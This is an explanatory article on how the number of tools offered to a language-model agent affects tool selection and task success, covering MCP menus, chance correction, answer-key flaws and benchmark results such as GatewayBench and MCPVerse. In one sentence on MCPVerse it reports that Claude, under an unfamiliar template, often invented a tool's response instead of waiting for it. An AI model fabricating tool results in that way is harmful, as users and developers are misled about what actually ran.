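# How the number of available tools affects whether a language-model agent picks the right one

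## How an agent chooses a tool, and how its choices are scored

A language-model agent is a program that gives a language model a task, carries out the actions the model selects, and returns the results to the model until the task ends. Each action is a call to a tool, which is a function such as a calendar search or a file deletion. The model's only information about a tool is its tool definition, which consists of a name, a description and a schema of the tool's parameters. The menu is the set of tools whose definitions are in the model's input when it chooses, and the menu size, N, is the number of tools in that set. An agent chooses from five tools in the same way as from several hundred, but the larger menu contains many more wrong choices.

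### One call from start to finish

The following definition describes a tool that looks up calendar entries.

```json
{
  "name": "find_events",
  "description": "Return the calendar events between two dates.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "start": {"type": "string", "description": "First day, YYYY-MM-DD"},
      "end": {"type": "string", "description": "Last day, YYYY-MM-DD"}
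    },
    "required": ["start", "end"]
  }
}
```

The developer's program sends this definition to the model along with the user's request. In its guide to function calling, OpenAI explains that its software inserts the definitions into the system message, a block of instructions ahead of the conversation, and bills them as input tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word that the model processes as one unit). To the model, then, a tool is some more text in the prompt. A small menu, without the parameter schemas, might look like this:

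| Tool | Description |
|---|---|
| `find_events` | Return the calendar events between two dates |
| `create_event` | Add an event to the calendar |
| `delete_event` | Remove an event from the calendar |
| `send_email` | Send an email to one recipient |
| `get_forecast` | Return the weather forecast for a city |

On Wednesday 7 October 2026 the user asks whether she is free tomorrow afternoon. Here `find_events` is the correct tool, meaning the one that a test's answer key accepts for the request, and the other four are distractors. The model responds with a short piece of structured text:

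```json
{"name": "find_events", "arguments": {"start": "2026-10-08", "end": "2026-10-08"}}
```

At this point nothing has accessed the calendar. The program reads the call, runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which then either replies to the user or writes another call. In this set-up the model chooses a tool by writing its name, and no separate component is involved in the choice. The prompt template in *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026) has this form. It puts the tool definitions in JSON between two tags and has the model write its call, also in JSON, between two others.

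The model can also choose not to call a tool. OpenAI tells developers to expect no call, one call or several in a response, and offers a setting that forces at least one call. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of how well developers describe their tools, defines selection as a function that takes a request and the available tool definitions and returns one tool or none.

### Why menus grow

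Many agents have far more than five tools, partly because of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a server offer tools to any compatible agent. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026), and the latest version dates from 28 July 2026. Before MCP, AI platforms used their own connectors, so a company that wanted its calendar service to work with several assistants had to build a connector for each one, whereas now it can write a single server.

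The application that runs the model, which the standard calls the host, connects to each server and sends it a `tools/list` request. The server replies with its tool definitions. The host then assembles a menu, which Model Context Protocol's architecture overview describes in a few lines of pseudo-code: start with an empty list, append every tool that each connected server returns, and register the combined list with the conversation. The loop removes no tools, so if *k* servers offer *n*₁, …, *n*ₖ tools, the menu holds N = *n*₁ + … + *n*ₖ, whether the user's request needs one of them or none. When the model later writes a call, the host forwards it to the right server as `tools/call`.

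In *MCP-Zero*, Fei, Zheng and Feng (2025) counted the tools that servers offer. They started with the 396 servers in the protocol's official repository in late April 2025, of which 262 were community contributions, and kept the 308 that had compliant tool definitions and adequate documentation. These servers offer 2,797 tools in total, with a median of 5 per server, a mean of 9.08 and a standard deviation of 11.40. Just over half (162) have five tools or fewer, while some have 60 or more.

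Because the distribution is so lopsided, the number of connected servers is a poor guide to N. Ten servers of median size provide 50 tools, and one of the large ones provides more than that by itself. Five servers drawn at random from the collection would provide about 45 tools on average, but the five in the test set of *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) provide 121. GitHub's server alone accounts for 26 tools and over 4,600 tokens of definitions. The count by Fei and colleagues also weights every server equally, however many users it has, so it cannot show which tools a typical user has available. Still, very few servers are enough to exceed the guideline from OpenAI, which advises developers to aim for fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn and calls this "just a soft suggestion".

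An agent's catalogue is all the tools it could reach. Developers can use a search step to pick a handful of these for the menu, rather than showing the model the whole catalogue. If the search misses the correct tool, the model cannot choose it.

### Three measures that can disagree

Selection accuracy is the share of choices in which the model picks the correct tool, whatever happens afterwards. Task success is the share of tasks the agent completes, which also depends on the arguments it writes, whether the call runs, and how it recovers from errors. When a search step chooses which tools the model sees, retrieval recall is the share of requests for which those tools include the correct one.

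A hypothetical example shows how much these can differ. An agent has a catalogue of 200 tools and faces 100 requests, each needing one tool. Its developer runs the test twice, once with a search that returns 5 tools and once with one that returns 20.

| Out of 100 requests | Menu of 5 | Menu of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tool reaches the menu (retrieval recall) | 85 | 96 |
| First choice is correct (selection accuracy) | 82 | 78 |
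| Correct first choice, but the task fails later | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong first choice, but the agent recovers | 2 | 12 |
| Agent completes the task (task success) | 76 | 82 |

The menu of 5 scores higher on selection accuracy but lower on the other two measures. It omits the correct tool in 15 cases, and the agent can rarely recover from that. The model makes more wrong first choices with the longer menu, but the correct tool is usually still available. If the developer counts only requests for which the correct tool reached the menu, selection accuracy becomes 96% (82 of 85) for the short menu and 81% (78 of 96) for the longer one, a much wider gap. Experimenters who want to study the choice alone avoid this ambiguity over which requests to count by placing the correct tool on every menu, which fixes recall at 100%.

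Published task-success figures can therefore be of very little use for judging selection. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 95 everyday tasks and a catalogue of 527 tools from 70 servers. Its annotators sorted the failed runs of two Claude models into badly worded searches, searches that missed the right tool, faulty calls to the right tool, and a remainder that included network timeouts. Nearly half were searches that missed the right tool. The scheme has no category for runs in which the search returned the right tool but the model picked another.

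### The chance level

A chooser that picks at random from N tools, one of them correct, is right 1/N of the time. That is 20% with 5 tools, 5% with 20 and 1% with 100. Raw accuracy can therefore fall as a menu grows even when the model recognises the correct tool exactly as often as before. Suppose it recognises the tool in a share *s* of requests and guesses evenly across the menu in the rest. Its accuracy is then

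A = *s* + (1 − *s*)/N.

For *s* = 0.6 this gives 68% at N = 5, 62% at N = 20 and 60.4% at N = 100. Nearly eight points disappear, and all of them were luck. Solving for *s* gives a corrected score,

*s* = (A − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N),

which comes to 0.6 at each of the three sizes. The correction matters most when one of the menus is very small. Between 50 and 500 tools, lucky guesses can account for less than two points, so a drop of twenty needs another explanation.

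Real models do not guess evenly. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, compared models' choices with this uniform baseline on lists of two, three and five tools. They found that models often took the first tool on the list when the candidates differed only in name. A model that can rule out all but two tools will guess right half the time, however long the list is. The chance level also assumes that the model calls a tool. If it may decline, a random chooser has N + 1 options, and the tester has to decide how to score a refusal. Li and colleagues let their models decline, then excluded those trials and failed requests, which together never exceeded 1.3% for any model and task.

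### When the answer key is wrong

An answer key usually lists one tool per request, but a real catalogue may hold several that would do the job. In metadata for 367,174 Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools, Li and colleagues found 169 named `send_email`. The MCP specification page *Tools* (2026) calls for unique names only within a single server, so two servers may both offer a tool named `search`. The host then has to tell them apart, for instance with a prefix.

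If a menu holds two equally good email tools but the answer key accepts only one, a model with no preference between them scores 50% even though it always picks a suitable tool. This scoring error tends to grow with the menu, since each added server may bring another adequate tool, so some of a measured decline in accuracy can come from the answer key. Testers can remove the duplicates or accept any suitable tool. Accepting *c* of the N tools on the menu raises chance accuracy from 1/N to *c*/N.

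Mo and colleagues concluded that exact tool matching was inadequate for their tasks, which often have several valid solutions. They had a second language model judge each run against a list of key points that a successful run must satisfy. This scoring doesn't depend on a single tool name, but the judge can make errors. It agreed with human annotators on only about four runs in five (the paper gives both 78.95% and 81.05%).

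A key that scores only the first call has a different defect, because it ignores any later correction by the agent. Under MCP, when a call fails, for example because a date is in the wrong format, the server returns an error message, and the specification recommends that the host pass it to the model so that the model can try again. In LiveMCPBench, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 5.59 executions and 2.71 tools per task. Some of the extra calls were presumably retries, although a task may also need the same tool twice.

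If an agent calls the wrong tool but then recovers and completes the task, selection accuracy still counts the call as a failure, while task success doesn't reflect it at all. Neither treatment is right for every tool, because some mistakes do more harm than others. If the model calls `get_forecast` when the user asked about her calendar, the agent loses a few seconds, but a mistaken call to `delete_event` may lose her the appointment. A wrong tool can also run without an error, and the model then has to detect the mistake from the result.

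### Three causes that rise together

Even with a good answer key and a correction for chance, selection accuracy may fall as N rises, for three possible reasons. The prompt gets longer, and a model may use information less reliably when it is surrounded by a lot of other text. The new tools may include similar distractors, whose names or descriptions are close to those of the correct tool. Or the number of options may lower accuracy by itself, even in a short prompt with dissimilar distractors, because the model has more candidates to compare. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) argue for separating this last possibility from prompt length, because finding a fact in a long text is a different task from comparing many candidates. They name tool selection as one of the settings where the difference matters.

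Adding tools usually lengthens the prompt, gives the agent more options, and makes it more likely that another tool resembles the correct one. Fei and colleagues measured 143 tokens for the definition of a single GitHub search tool, so a hundred like it would take 14,300. If each incorrect tool independently had a 2% chance of being similar enough to the correct one to cause confusion, the chance of at least one such tool in a menu of N would be 1 − 0.98^(N−1), or about 8% for 5 tools and 86% for 100. In practice, confusable tools probably come in clusters, since tools from one server share a subject and often a naming style.

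A plain curve of accuracy against menu size therefore fits any of the three explanations, or a mixture. Fei and colleagues compared two menus on API-Bank, an older test of tool use, one with the tools of a single subject area and one with the full set of 48. For single-turn requests, the larger menu raised the average token count from 312 to 6,308, so a difference in accuracy could come from the extra text as easily as from the extra options. The mix of distractors also changed, perhaps in a way that helps the agent, because tools from other subject areas are likely to resemble the correct one less.

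To separate the effects of prompt length, similarity between tools, and the number of tools, an experimenter has to vary one and hold the other two constant. A padding control lengthens the prompt with irrelevant text while keeping the tools the same. Lin and colleagues ran one with up to 7,520 added tokens. To test similarity, the experimenter can replace unrelated distractors with the same number of similar ones of about the same length. The number of tools is harder to isolate because each extra tool adds at least a few words to the prompt. Shortening the definitions as tools are added keeps the total length constant but gives the model less information about each tool.

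## Measured accuracy as tools are added

The simplest way to study the effect of the number of tools is to keep the tasks fixed and lengthen the tool list. This gives developers a practical measure of how much worse an agent performs after someone connects more servers to it, though it can't separate the three causes.

*GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the longest menus that any model could still read. It studied gateways, which are programs that collect the tools of many MCP servers and offer them to an agent through one connection. A "flattened" gateway puts every definition on the menu. Agents attempted 150 tasks in customer management, finance and travel through four such gateways, first with the tasks' own tools and then with 500, 1,000 and 1,500 irrelevant tools added. The study also included a smaller test on MCP-Universe, an older benchmark built on real servers.

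*MCPVerse* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on 250 tasks with three menus of tools. The smallest menu held only the servers annotators had marked as necessary for the task, the middle one 32 servers with over 220 tools, and the largest 65 servers with over 550. *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) started with 42 tools in a simulated workplace and added up to 1,958 real ones from a public catalogue. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested small open-weight models on TGB, a synthetic benchmark with 15 tools, and extended it with invented tools such as `TaxCalc` and `PayrollForecast`.

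None of these four experiments reports selection accuracy. Three report task success, and the fourth reports answer accuracy in a set-up where the model makes no tool calls.

| Experiment | Model | Tasks | Tools on the menu | Measure | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, main test | GPT-5.1, OpenAI Agents SDK | 150 | Task's own, then +500, +1,000, +1,500 | Task success | 75.3, 75.0, 72.0, 65.3 |
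| Same | GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | 150 | Same | Task success | 86.7, 88.4, 82.9, 80.7 |
| Same | GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | 150 | Same | Task success | 87.2, 87.2, 86.7, 83.3 |
| Zheng and colleagues, MCP-Universe | GPT-5.1, OpenAI Agents SDK | 74 | Task's own +158, +254, +358 | Task success | 52.3, 52.0, 54.0 |
| Rai, final test | Qwen3.8-27B | 10 | 42, 200, 2,000 | Task success | 90, 80, prompt too long |
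| Rai, development run | Qwen3.8-27B | 10 | 42, 200, 2,000 | Task success | 90, 90, prompt too long |
| Lei and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet | 250 | Minimal, 220+, 550+ | Task success | 62.3, 62.4, 44.2 |
| Same | Qwen3-235B-2507 | 250 | Minimal, 220+, 550+ | Task success | 44.8, 53.2, 31.6 |
| Same | GLM-4.5 | 250 | Minimal, 220+ | Task success | 55.0, 59.1 |
| Same | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 250 | Minimal, 220+ | Task success | 56.6, 52.1 |
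| Same | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 250 | Minimal, 220+ | Task success | 56.4, 49.9 |
| Same | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 250 | Minimal, 220+ | Task success | 46.8, 32.2 |
| Same | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 250 | Minimal, 220+ | Task success | 48.7, 45.3 |
| Same | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 250 | Minimal, 220+ | Task success | 42.1, 37.7 |
| Same | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 250 | Minimal, 220+ | Task success | 27.7, 18.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 400 | 15, 120 | Answer accuracy, no calls by the model | 67.7, 50.8 |
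| Same | Qwen3.5-9B | 400 | 30, 240 | Answer accuracy, no calls by the model | 44.6, 34.5 |

### Hundreds of irrelevant tools

GPT-5.4 completed as many tasks with 500 irrelevant tools as with none, but its completion rate was 3.9 points lower with 1,500. GPT-5.1's completion rate also held steady up to 500 tools in OpenAI's own harness (the program that runs the model and executes its calls), then fell about ten points by 1,500. These figures are averages over the four gateways.

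Almost all of the loss in accuracy came after the first 500 tools had been added. With GPT-5.4, the average turn grew from 8,300 tokens to 233,300, or about 150 tokens per added tool. If the tasks' own tools had definitions of similar length, the starting menu held at most about 55 tools. In that case, the first 500 additions made the menu at least ten times as long, and the next thousand at most tripled it. If each doubling of the menu lowered accuracy by the same number of points, most of the loss would have come from the first 500 additions.

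These are single runs, however. With 150 tasks and a success rate of 75%, sampling error alone is about 3.5 points for one gateway. Results also varied by gateway. GPT-5.1's success rate fell from 75.3% to 57.3% through LiteLLM, but only from 73.3% to 72.0% through Agentgateway, where it had risen to 78.7% with 500 added tools. About three quarters of GPT-5.4's average loss came from one gateway, Lunar. LiteLLM and Lunar both sort tools by server name, which might matter if a tool's position in the list affects whether models pick it. But that ordering can't explain the results in OpenClaw, another harness, where the largest loss came through AgentCore.

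Zheng and colleagues also ran three gateways that hide tools until the agent searches for them. These give a rough check on noise because the model reads few or none of the irrelevant definitions. Average success with GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's harness still fell by 5.5 points between 0 and 1,500 added tools. Harder searches may explain some of that drop, but its size makes a 3.9-point loss for GPT-5.4 look very uncertain, while the ten-point loss for GPT-5.1 is more convincing.

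The MCP-Universe result adds little. It covers only one flattened gateway, Agentgateway, which was the least affected in the main test. It also has no run without added tools, so it can't show whether the first 158 added tools reduced accuracy.

The choice of distractors matters more. For each domain, Zheng and colleagues had a language model summarise the typical tasks and discard every server whose tools overlapped with them. The added tools were dummies that returned an error whenever an agent called one, so a dummy that looked suitable would have caused failures that a working tool would not. The filter makes the experiment fair, but it also removes the distractors most likely to mislead a model. A company that connects three ticketing systems with overlapping tools to one agent should expect a larger drop in accuracy as tools are added.

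Rai's test also used real tool definitions as distractors, but ten tasks are too few to measure accuracy precisely. The fall from 90% to 80% is a difference of one task, and the development run had no fall. An exact 95% confidence interval for nine successes in ten runs goes from about 55% to nearly 100%. The effect on token use and time is clearer. In the final test, going from 42 tools to 200 raised token use per task from about 16,000 to 148,000 and average time from 3.4 to 20.5 seconds. At 2,000 tools, the definitions no longer fitted in the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in, so it completed no tasks. The same model completed nine of the ten when it could search the catalogue and write scripts, so the tasks themselves were still feasible.

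GPT-5.4 in GatewayBench also took three times as long with 1,500 extra tools, 64.1 seconds against 20.8. For capable models, then, adding tools slows responses well before it clearly reduces accuracy.

*EarthVerse* (Cui, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents investigate natural disasters using files of reports, measurements and satellite data. In the comparison condition, a router picked the 20 most relevant tools. When the researchers also told the agent which kinds of tool would be useful, its score rose by 2.19 points out of 100 (95% interval −3.55 to +7.28). Telling it which files were relevant raised the score by 14.72 points. This agent had much more trouble finding the evidence than choosing tools. Bad tool choices may matter more elsewhere, because six general operations, such as reading a file and running Python, are enough for every task in this benchmark.

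### Added tools that can do the job

When MCPVerse increased the available tools from the minimal set to more than 220, Qwen3-235B-2507 gained 8.4 points and GLM-4.5 gained 4.1. Claude 4 Sonnet stayed level, and six other models lost between 3.4 and 14.6 points. The two models probably gained because the added tools work and some of them offer another way to complete the task.

In one case that Lei and colleagues describe, Claude 4 Sonnet had the minimal menu and tried the tools the annotators intended, but it passed a string where the server required a true-or-false value, received an authorisation error and gave up. With the middle menu, it made the same mistake, then switched to a general `fetch` tool and completed the task. A test of selection accuracy would have counted `fetch` as a distractor, but MCPVerse scores only the outcome, so the larger menu helped here.

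The benefit disappeared when the menu grew from 220 to 550 tools. Claude 4 Sonnet's score fell by 18.2 points and Qwen3-235B-2507's by 21.6, leaving both well below their scores on the minimal menu. The 220-tool menu already contained every tool that the annotators considered necessary for any task. The servers added after that could still supply alternatives, but some were included only as distractors because the experimenters could not reliably score tasks that used them. It is plausible that the first additions brought enough useful alternatives to offset the extra mistakes and that the later ones did not.

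The table omits three of the twelve models, GPT-5, GPT-4o and Kimi K2, because Lei and colleagues changed how those models made calls as the menu grew. The models' normal interfaces had a limit of 128 tools. To offer 220, Lei and colleagues pasted all the definitions into the system prompt and asked for calls in a prescribed JSON format. GPT-5 fell from 68.1% on the minimal menu to 23.4% on the middle one, but the change in how it made calls may explain some of that drop.

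It is more complicated than that. On the minimal menu GPT-5 scored about the same with pasted definitions (68.3%) as through its normal interface, so the format did no harm by itself. Long menus and pasted definitions together did the damage. Several other models had scores for both methods on both menus:

| Model | Normal interface, minimal → 220+ | Pasted definitions, minimal → 220+ |
|---|---|---|
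| Claude 4 Sonnet | 62.3 → 62.4 | 35.6 → 15.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 44.8 → 53.2 | 49.7 → 38.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 56.6 → 52.1 | 55.1 → 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 46.8 → 32.2 | 45.8 → 24.9 |

For Qwen3-235B-2507, the calling format determines whether the larger set of tools raises or lowers accuracy. The experimenters attribute Claude's poor results to a mismatch between their template and the one used in its training. With their template, Claude often invented the tool's response instead of waiting for it. An agent that passes tools to a model in an unfamiliar format may therefore lose accuracy much faster as tools are added than it would with the model's normal interface, and its developer could easily mistake a formatting problem for a problem with the number of tools.

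MCPVerse also has flaws in its reported results. The four numbers it gives for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the largest tool set, including the breakdown by difficulty, are identical to those for GPT-4o with the middle one. This is probably a copying error, and the table above omits the Gemini score. The paper lists a 128-tool limit for the DeepSeek models but doesn't explain how they got normal-interface scores with 220 tools.

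### A decline without any calls

The two steady declines in small models come from TGB, where the model never chooses a tool. The benchmark runs every available tool once and lists the outputs in the prompt, one entry per tool. The prompt contains no tool definitions, and the model has to give a short answer.

In one request, a buyer has already paid 960.00 for 12 units of a product priced in one currency and settled in another, and the model has to find how much the settlement value exceeds the prepayment. The document tool returns a unit price of 63.52, and the exchange tool returns a rate of 1.275. The calculator multiplies the price, the rate and the 12 units to get 971.86, so the answer is 11.86. With 120 tools, these three outputs appear among 117 others, which include irrelevant numbers such as "TorqueIndex: 79.50".

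Qwen2.5-7B's fall from 67.7% with 15 tools to 50.8% with 120 measures how well the model picks useful results from a growing list. This is somewhat like picking a tool, but the model compares outputs instead of descriptions and has no chance to act on a mistake. Zhang and colleagues averaged three runs for the 120-tool figure but used only one for the 15-tool figure. Qwen3.5-9B's decline is measured from 30 tools to 240. Both ranges span three doublings, and the average loss per doubling is 5.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.4 for Qwen3.5-9B.

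The prompts in this test are short. In a related run with 120 tools, Qwen2.5-7B received about 1,830 tokens per request, fewer than GPT-5.4 received in GatewayBench with no tools added. GPT-5.1 was unaffected by 500 tool definitions that would take roughly 75,000 tokens. Prompt length alone therefore cannot determine how much accuracy a model loses, at least when the models differ this much.

### Why the curves differ

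Stronger models generally lose less. In GatewayBench, GPT-5.4 lost 3.9 points and GPT-5.1 lost 10.0 in the same harness. Zhang and colleagues ran other models on TGB with 120 tools, using eight of its ten task families. Qwen2.5-14B scored between 76% and 82%, compared with 88.0% on 15 tools and all ten families. Qwen3-8B scored between 20% and 23%, compared with 56.5%. The change in families makes these comparisons rough, but it is unlikely to explain a gap that wide by itself.

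Rai tested three models on 119 tasks, once with all 42 tools available and again with a shortlist averaging 2.6 tools. A separate small model chose the shortlist and left out a necessary tool in three tasks. Having all 42 tools evidently hurt only the weakest model, Nemotron-3-Nano, whose accuracy rose from 36.1% to 56.3% with the shortlist. Gemma-4-26B stayed at 86.6%, and Qwen3.8-27B fell from 85.7% to 82.4%.

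Some models may handle large menus better partly because they have larger context windows. The middle menu in MCPVerse uses about 44,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3-0324 had a 64,000-token window, which left about 20,000 for the task, and it lost 14.6 points. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus had a 128,000-token window and lost 4.5 points. The newer model may choose tools better, or it may have had more space for tool results. In Rai's development runs, Nemotron failed several long tasks because the accumulated log pages exceeded its window.

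The harness, the program around the model, also affects both starting accuracy and how much is lost as tools are added. With 1,500 irrelevant tools added, GPT-5.1 dropped 6.0 points from 86.7% in OpenClaw and 10.0 points from 75.3% in OpenAI's harness. At every menu size, its accuracy was higher in OpenClaw by more than it lost to the added tools in either harness. An accuracy figure for GPT-5.1 with 1,500 tools is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which harness was used.

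The number of steps should also matter. Suppose a task needs *k* tool choices, the model makes each one correctly with probability *p*, and it recovers from a wrong choice with probability *r*. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is

P = [*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*]^*k*.

If a longer list of tools lowers *p* from 0.99 to 0.97, success without recovery falls by two points in a one-step task and from 90% to 74% in a ten-step task. If the agent recovers from four in five wrong choices, the ten-step figures become 98% and 94%. The same loss in selection accuracy can therefore lower ten-step success by sixteen points or by four, depending on how often the agent recovers from wrong choices.

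The MCPVerse results do not follow this pattern neatly. Its easiest tasks take one or two steps, and its hardest usually take more than five. When the number of available tools grew from 220 to 550, Claude 4 Sonnet fell from 75.9% to 45.8% on the easiest tasks, but only from 50.9% to 46.2% on the hardest. Qwen3-235B-2507 lost 19.6 points on the easiest and 17.2 on the hardest. Perhaps the longer tasks gave the models more chances to notice and fix a wrong choice, or the hard tasks that were still solvable at 220 tools had unusually obvious tools. The published scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but they are evidence against the idea that Claude's accuracy fell only because it ran out of context space, since accuracy should then have dropped most on long tasks.

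The experiments differ in how easily an agent can recover from choosing the wrong tool. In TGB the model has one attempt, and wrong results look like plausible numbers. In GatewayBench an irrelevant tool returns an error, so the agent can see immediately that it should try something else. In MCPVerse the agent may find a different tool that works. Accuracy on TGB falls sharply even at a small menu size, as one would expect when the model can't recover, but TGB also has the smallest models, which could also explain the decline. Separating the two explanations would require running GPT-5.4 on TGB or Qwen2.5-7B on GatewayBench.

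### The claim of a limit at 20 to 50 tools

Several results in the table contradict the popular claim that agents work reliably up to some fixed number of tools, usually placed between 20 and 50, and break down beyond it. Claude 4 Sonnet did as well with more than 220 tools as with the minimal menu, and two other models did better with the larger menu. In GatewayBench, GPT-5.4 started with a menu of at most about 55 tools, and adding 500 more did not lower its accuracy.

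Shortening the menu can also improve accuracy when an agent has fewer than 20 tools, contrary to the claimed threshold. Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on GTA-Atomic, a benchmark of questions about images in which the agent chooses and calls tools. They compared a menu of 14 tools with smaller menus, which they had fitted to each type of task using a separate set of requests. Six of the seven models answered more of the 112 test questions correctly with the smaller menus. Qwen3-8B rose from 10.7% to 22.3%, while Qwen2.5-14B fell from 8.0% to 7.1%, a difference of one question.

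None of these experiments tested several tool counts between 20 and 50, so a particular model's accuracy could still drop sharply somewhere in that range. They do rule out a limit that applies to all models. OpenAI's advice to start a turn with fewer than 20 functions is better understood as a cautious default, which also saves tokens, than as the point where accuracy collapses.

Real fixed limits do exist, but they come from interfaces and context windows. In 2025, Lei and colleagues ran into a cap of 128 tools for GPT-4o and GPT-5 and one of 512 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Where there is no such cap, the largest possible menu is roughly

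N_max = (*W* − *R*) / *d*,

where *W* is the size of the context window, *R* the space reserved for the conversation and tool results, and *d* the average length of a definition. The 552 tools in MCPVerse take up about 147,000 tokens, or 266 each. A model with a window of 200,000 tokens, 50,000 of them reserved, could accept about 560 such tools. With definitions of 150 tokens, as in GatewayBench, it could accept 1,000.

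## Prompt length against number of options

A list of 1,000 tools can take up 150,000 tokens or more of the prompt, and researchers who see accuracy fall often blame the length without testing it. *AgentFlux* (2025) reports that Qwen-2.5-7B's score on a tool-use benchmark fell from 16% to 10.4% when the number of tools rose from 12 to 30, and attributes the fall to the longer context. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, gives the same explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 24.9% to 18.0% on tasks where tools help, after the researchers removed a search filter and showed the model all 158 tools. Both experiments also increased the number of options, so they don't show that length was the cause. In *InData* (2025), a test of data analysis, large models did better with all 100 tools than with only the necessary ones, while small models did worse.

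A padding control can separate length from the number of options. Write A(N, L) for accuracy with N tools in a prompt of L tokens. When a menu grows from N₀ to N₁ tools and the prompt from L₀ to L₁ tokens, the total change in accuracy is

A(N₁, L₁) − A(N₀, L₀) = [A(N₀, L₁) − A(N₀, L₀)] + [A(N₁, L₁) − A(N₀, L₁)].

The experimenter measures the first bracket by keeping the small menu and adding filler until the prompt is as long as it would be with the large menu. The second bracket is the effect of replacing that filler with real options. Suppose a model scores 95% with 10 tools, 80% with 100, and 92% with 10 tools plus enough filler to match the length of the 100. Length then accounts for 3 of the 15 percentage points lost, and the extra options account for 12. Those 12 points still combine the effect of the number of options with the effect of their similarity to the correct one. The subtraction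 works only if the filler reaches the full length L₁ and a token of filler is about as hard to read as a token of tool definition.

### Accuracy from 5 to 640 candidates

Lin and colleagues ran both parts of this comparison, but not on tool calls. Their models had to pick the relevant document for a question, the diagnosis for a hospital record, the category of a scientific paper or a product, or the answer to an exam question. Each prompt contained an instruction, a query and a numbered list of N candidates, of which exactly one was correct, and the model replied with a number. N doubled at each step from 5 to 160, and each of the six datasets supplied 200 items.

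They repeated the test with 1,000 items from HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one document. They also extended the test on MIMIC, a database of hospital records, to 640 candidates.

| Task | Model | N = 5 | N = 160 | N = 320 | N = 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 1,000 items | Phi-4-mini | 88.0% | 28.7% | – | – |
| Same | Llama-3.1-8B | 95.3% | 62.2% | – | – |
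| Same | Qwen3-30B | 99.3% | 91.2% | – | – |
| MIMIC, 200 items | Phi-4-mini | 85.0% | 9.0% | – | about 0% |
| Same | GPT-5.4 | 98.5% | 77.5% | 68.0% | 49.0% |

On MIMIC with 640 candidates, accuracy fell to about 2% for Llama-3.1-8B and about 9% for Qwen3-30B. Chance guessing explains very little of these declines. Correcting for it reduces Phi-4-mini's loss on HotpotQA from 59.3 points to 56.8. Sampling error can't explain the declines either, because with 1,000 items the 95% intervals are at most about plus or minus 3 points. Lin and colleagues also had models reason step by step, criticise their own first choice, study worked examples or compare candidates two at a time. Some of these methods raised accuracy, but it still fell as the list grew.

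An agent's tool choice has the same basic form, but its losses may differ in size from these for several reasons. Developers train models to call functions, whereas few people ask a model to choose from 160 numbered diagnoses. A tool's name often shares words with the request, which a candidate's number never does. The candidates in each task are also all of one kind, and two diagnoses may be more alike than a calendar search and a payroll report. Finally, an agent can often try again after a bad call.

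GPT-5.4 has results on both sides of this divide. In GatewayBench it completed as many tasks with 500 irrelevant tools added, whose definitions took roughly 75,000 tokens, as with none. On MIMIC it picked the right diagnosis only 49.0% of the time from 640 candidates, whose text comes to about 74,500 tokens at the dataset's average length. The two tests measure different things, but the GatewayBench result shows that adding 75,000 tokens and several hundred options is not enough to lower this model's score. It must matter a great deal what the options are and how hard they are to tell apart.

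### Padding the same tasks

For the padding control, Lin and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and added between 235 and 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text. The table gives the unpadded accuracy and the change in percentage points at each length.

| Task | Model | No padding | +235 | +470 | +940 | +1,880 | +3,760 | +7,520 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Phi-4-mini | 72.0% | +7.0 | +7.0 | +5.5 | +7.0 | +6.0 | +2.5 |
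| HotpotQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 86.5% | +0.5 | +2.0 | +0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-30B | 99.0% | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| MIMIC | Phi-4-mini | 35.0% | −5.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 | −3.0 | −1.5 | −5.0 |
| MIMIC | Llama-3.1-8B | 56.0% | −3.5 | −6.0 | −5.5 | −8.5 | −7.5 | −8.5 |
| MIMIC | Qwen3-30B | 80.0% | −2.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −4.5 | −3.0 | −3.0 |

Padding did no meaningful harm on HotpotQA, and Phi-4-mini's score improved. On MIMIC, padding lowered every score, but by at most 8.5 points. By comparison, Phi-4-mini lost 76 points when the list grew from 5 candidates to 160. With 200 items, many of the individual changes are small enough to be noise. Llama-3.1-8B's losses on MIMIC are probably real, because its score fell in all six comparisons and the losses grew somewhat with length.

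Lin and colleagues do not state how many candidates were on the list in this test, but the unpadded scores suggest more than 5 and fewer than 160, if the prompts were otherwise the same as in the main experiment. In that experiment, with 200 items, Phi-4-mini's score on HotpotQA was 83.0% with 5 candidates and 19.5% with 160, compared with 72.0% in the unpadded version of this test. On MIMIC, it scored 85.0% with 5 candidates and 9.0% with 160, compared with 35.0% here. The filler is a repeated 47-token passage, and the six lengths correspond to 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 copies, so Lin and colleagues seem to have added one copy for each candidate in the main experiment.

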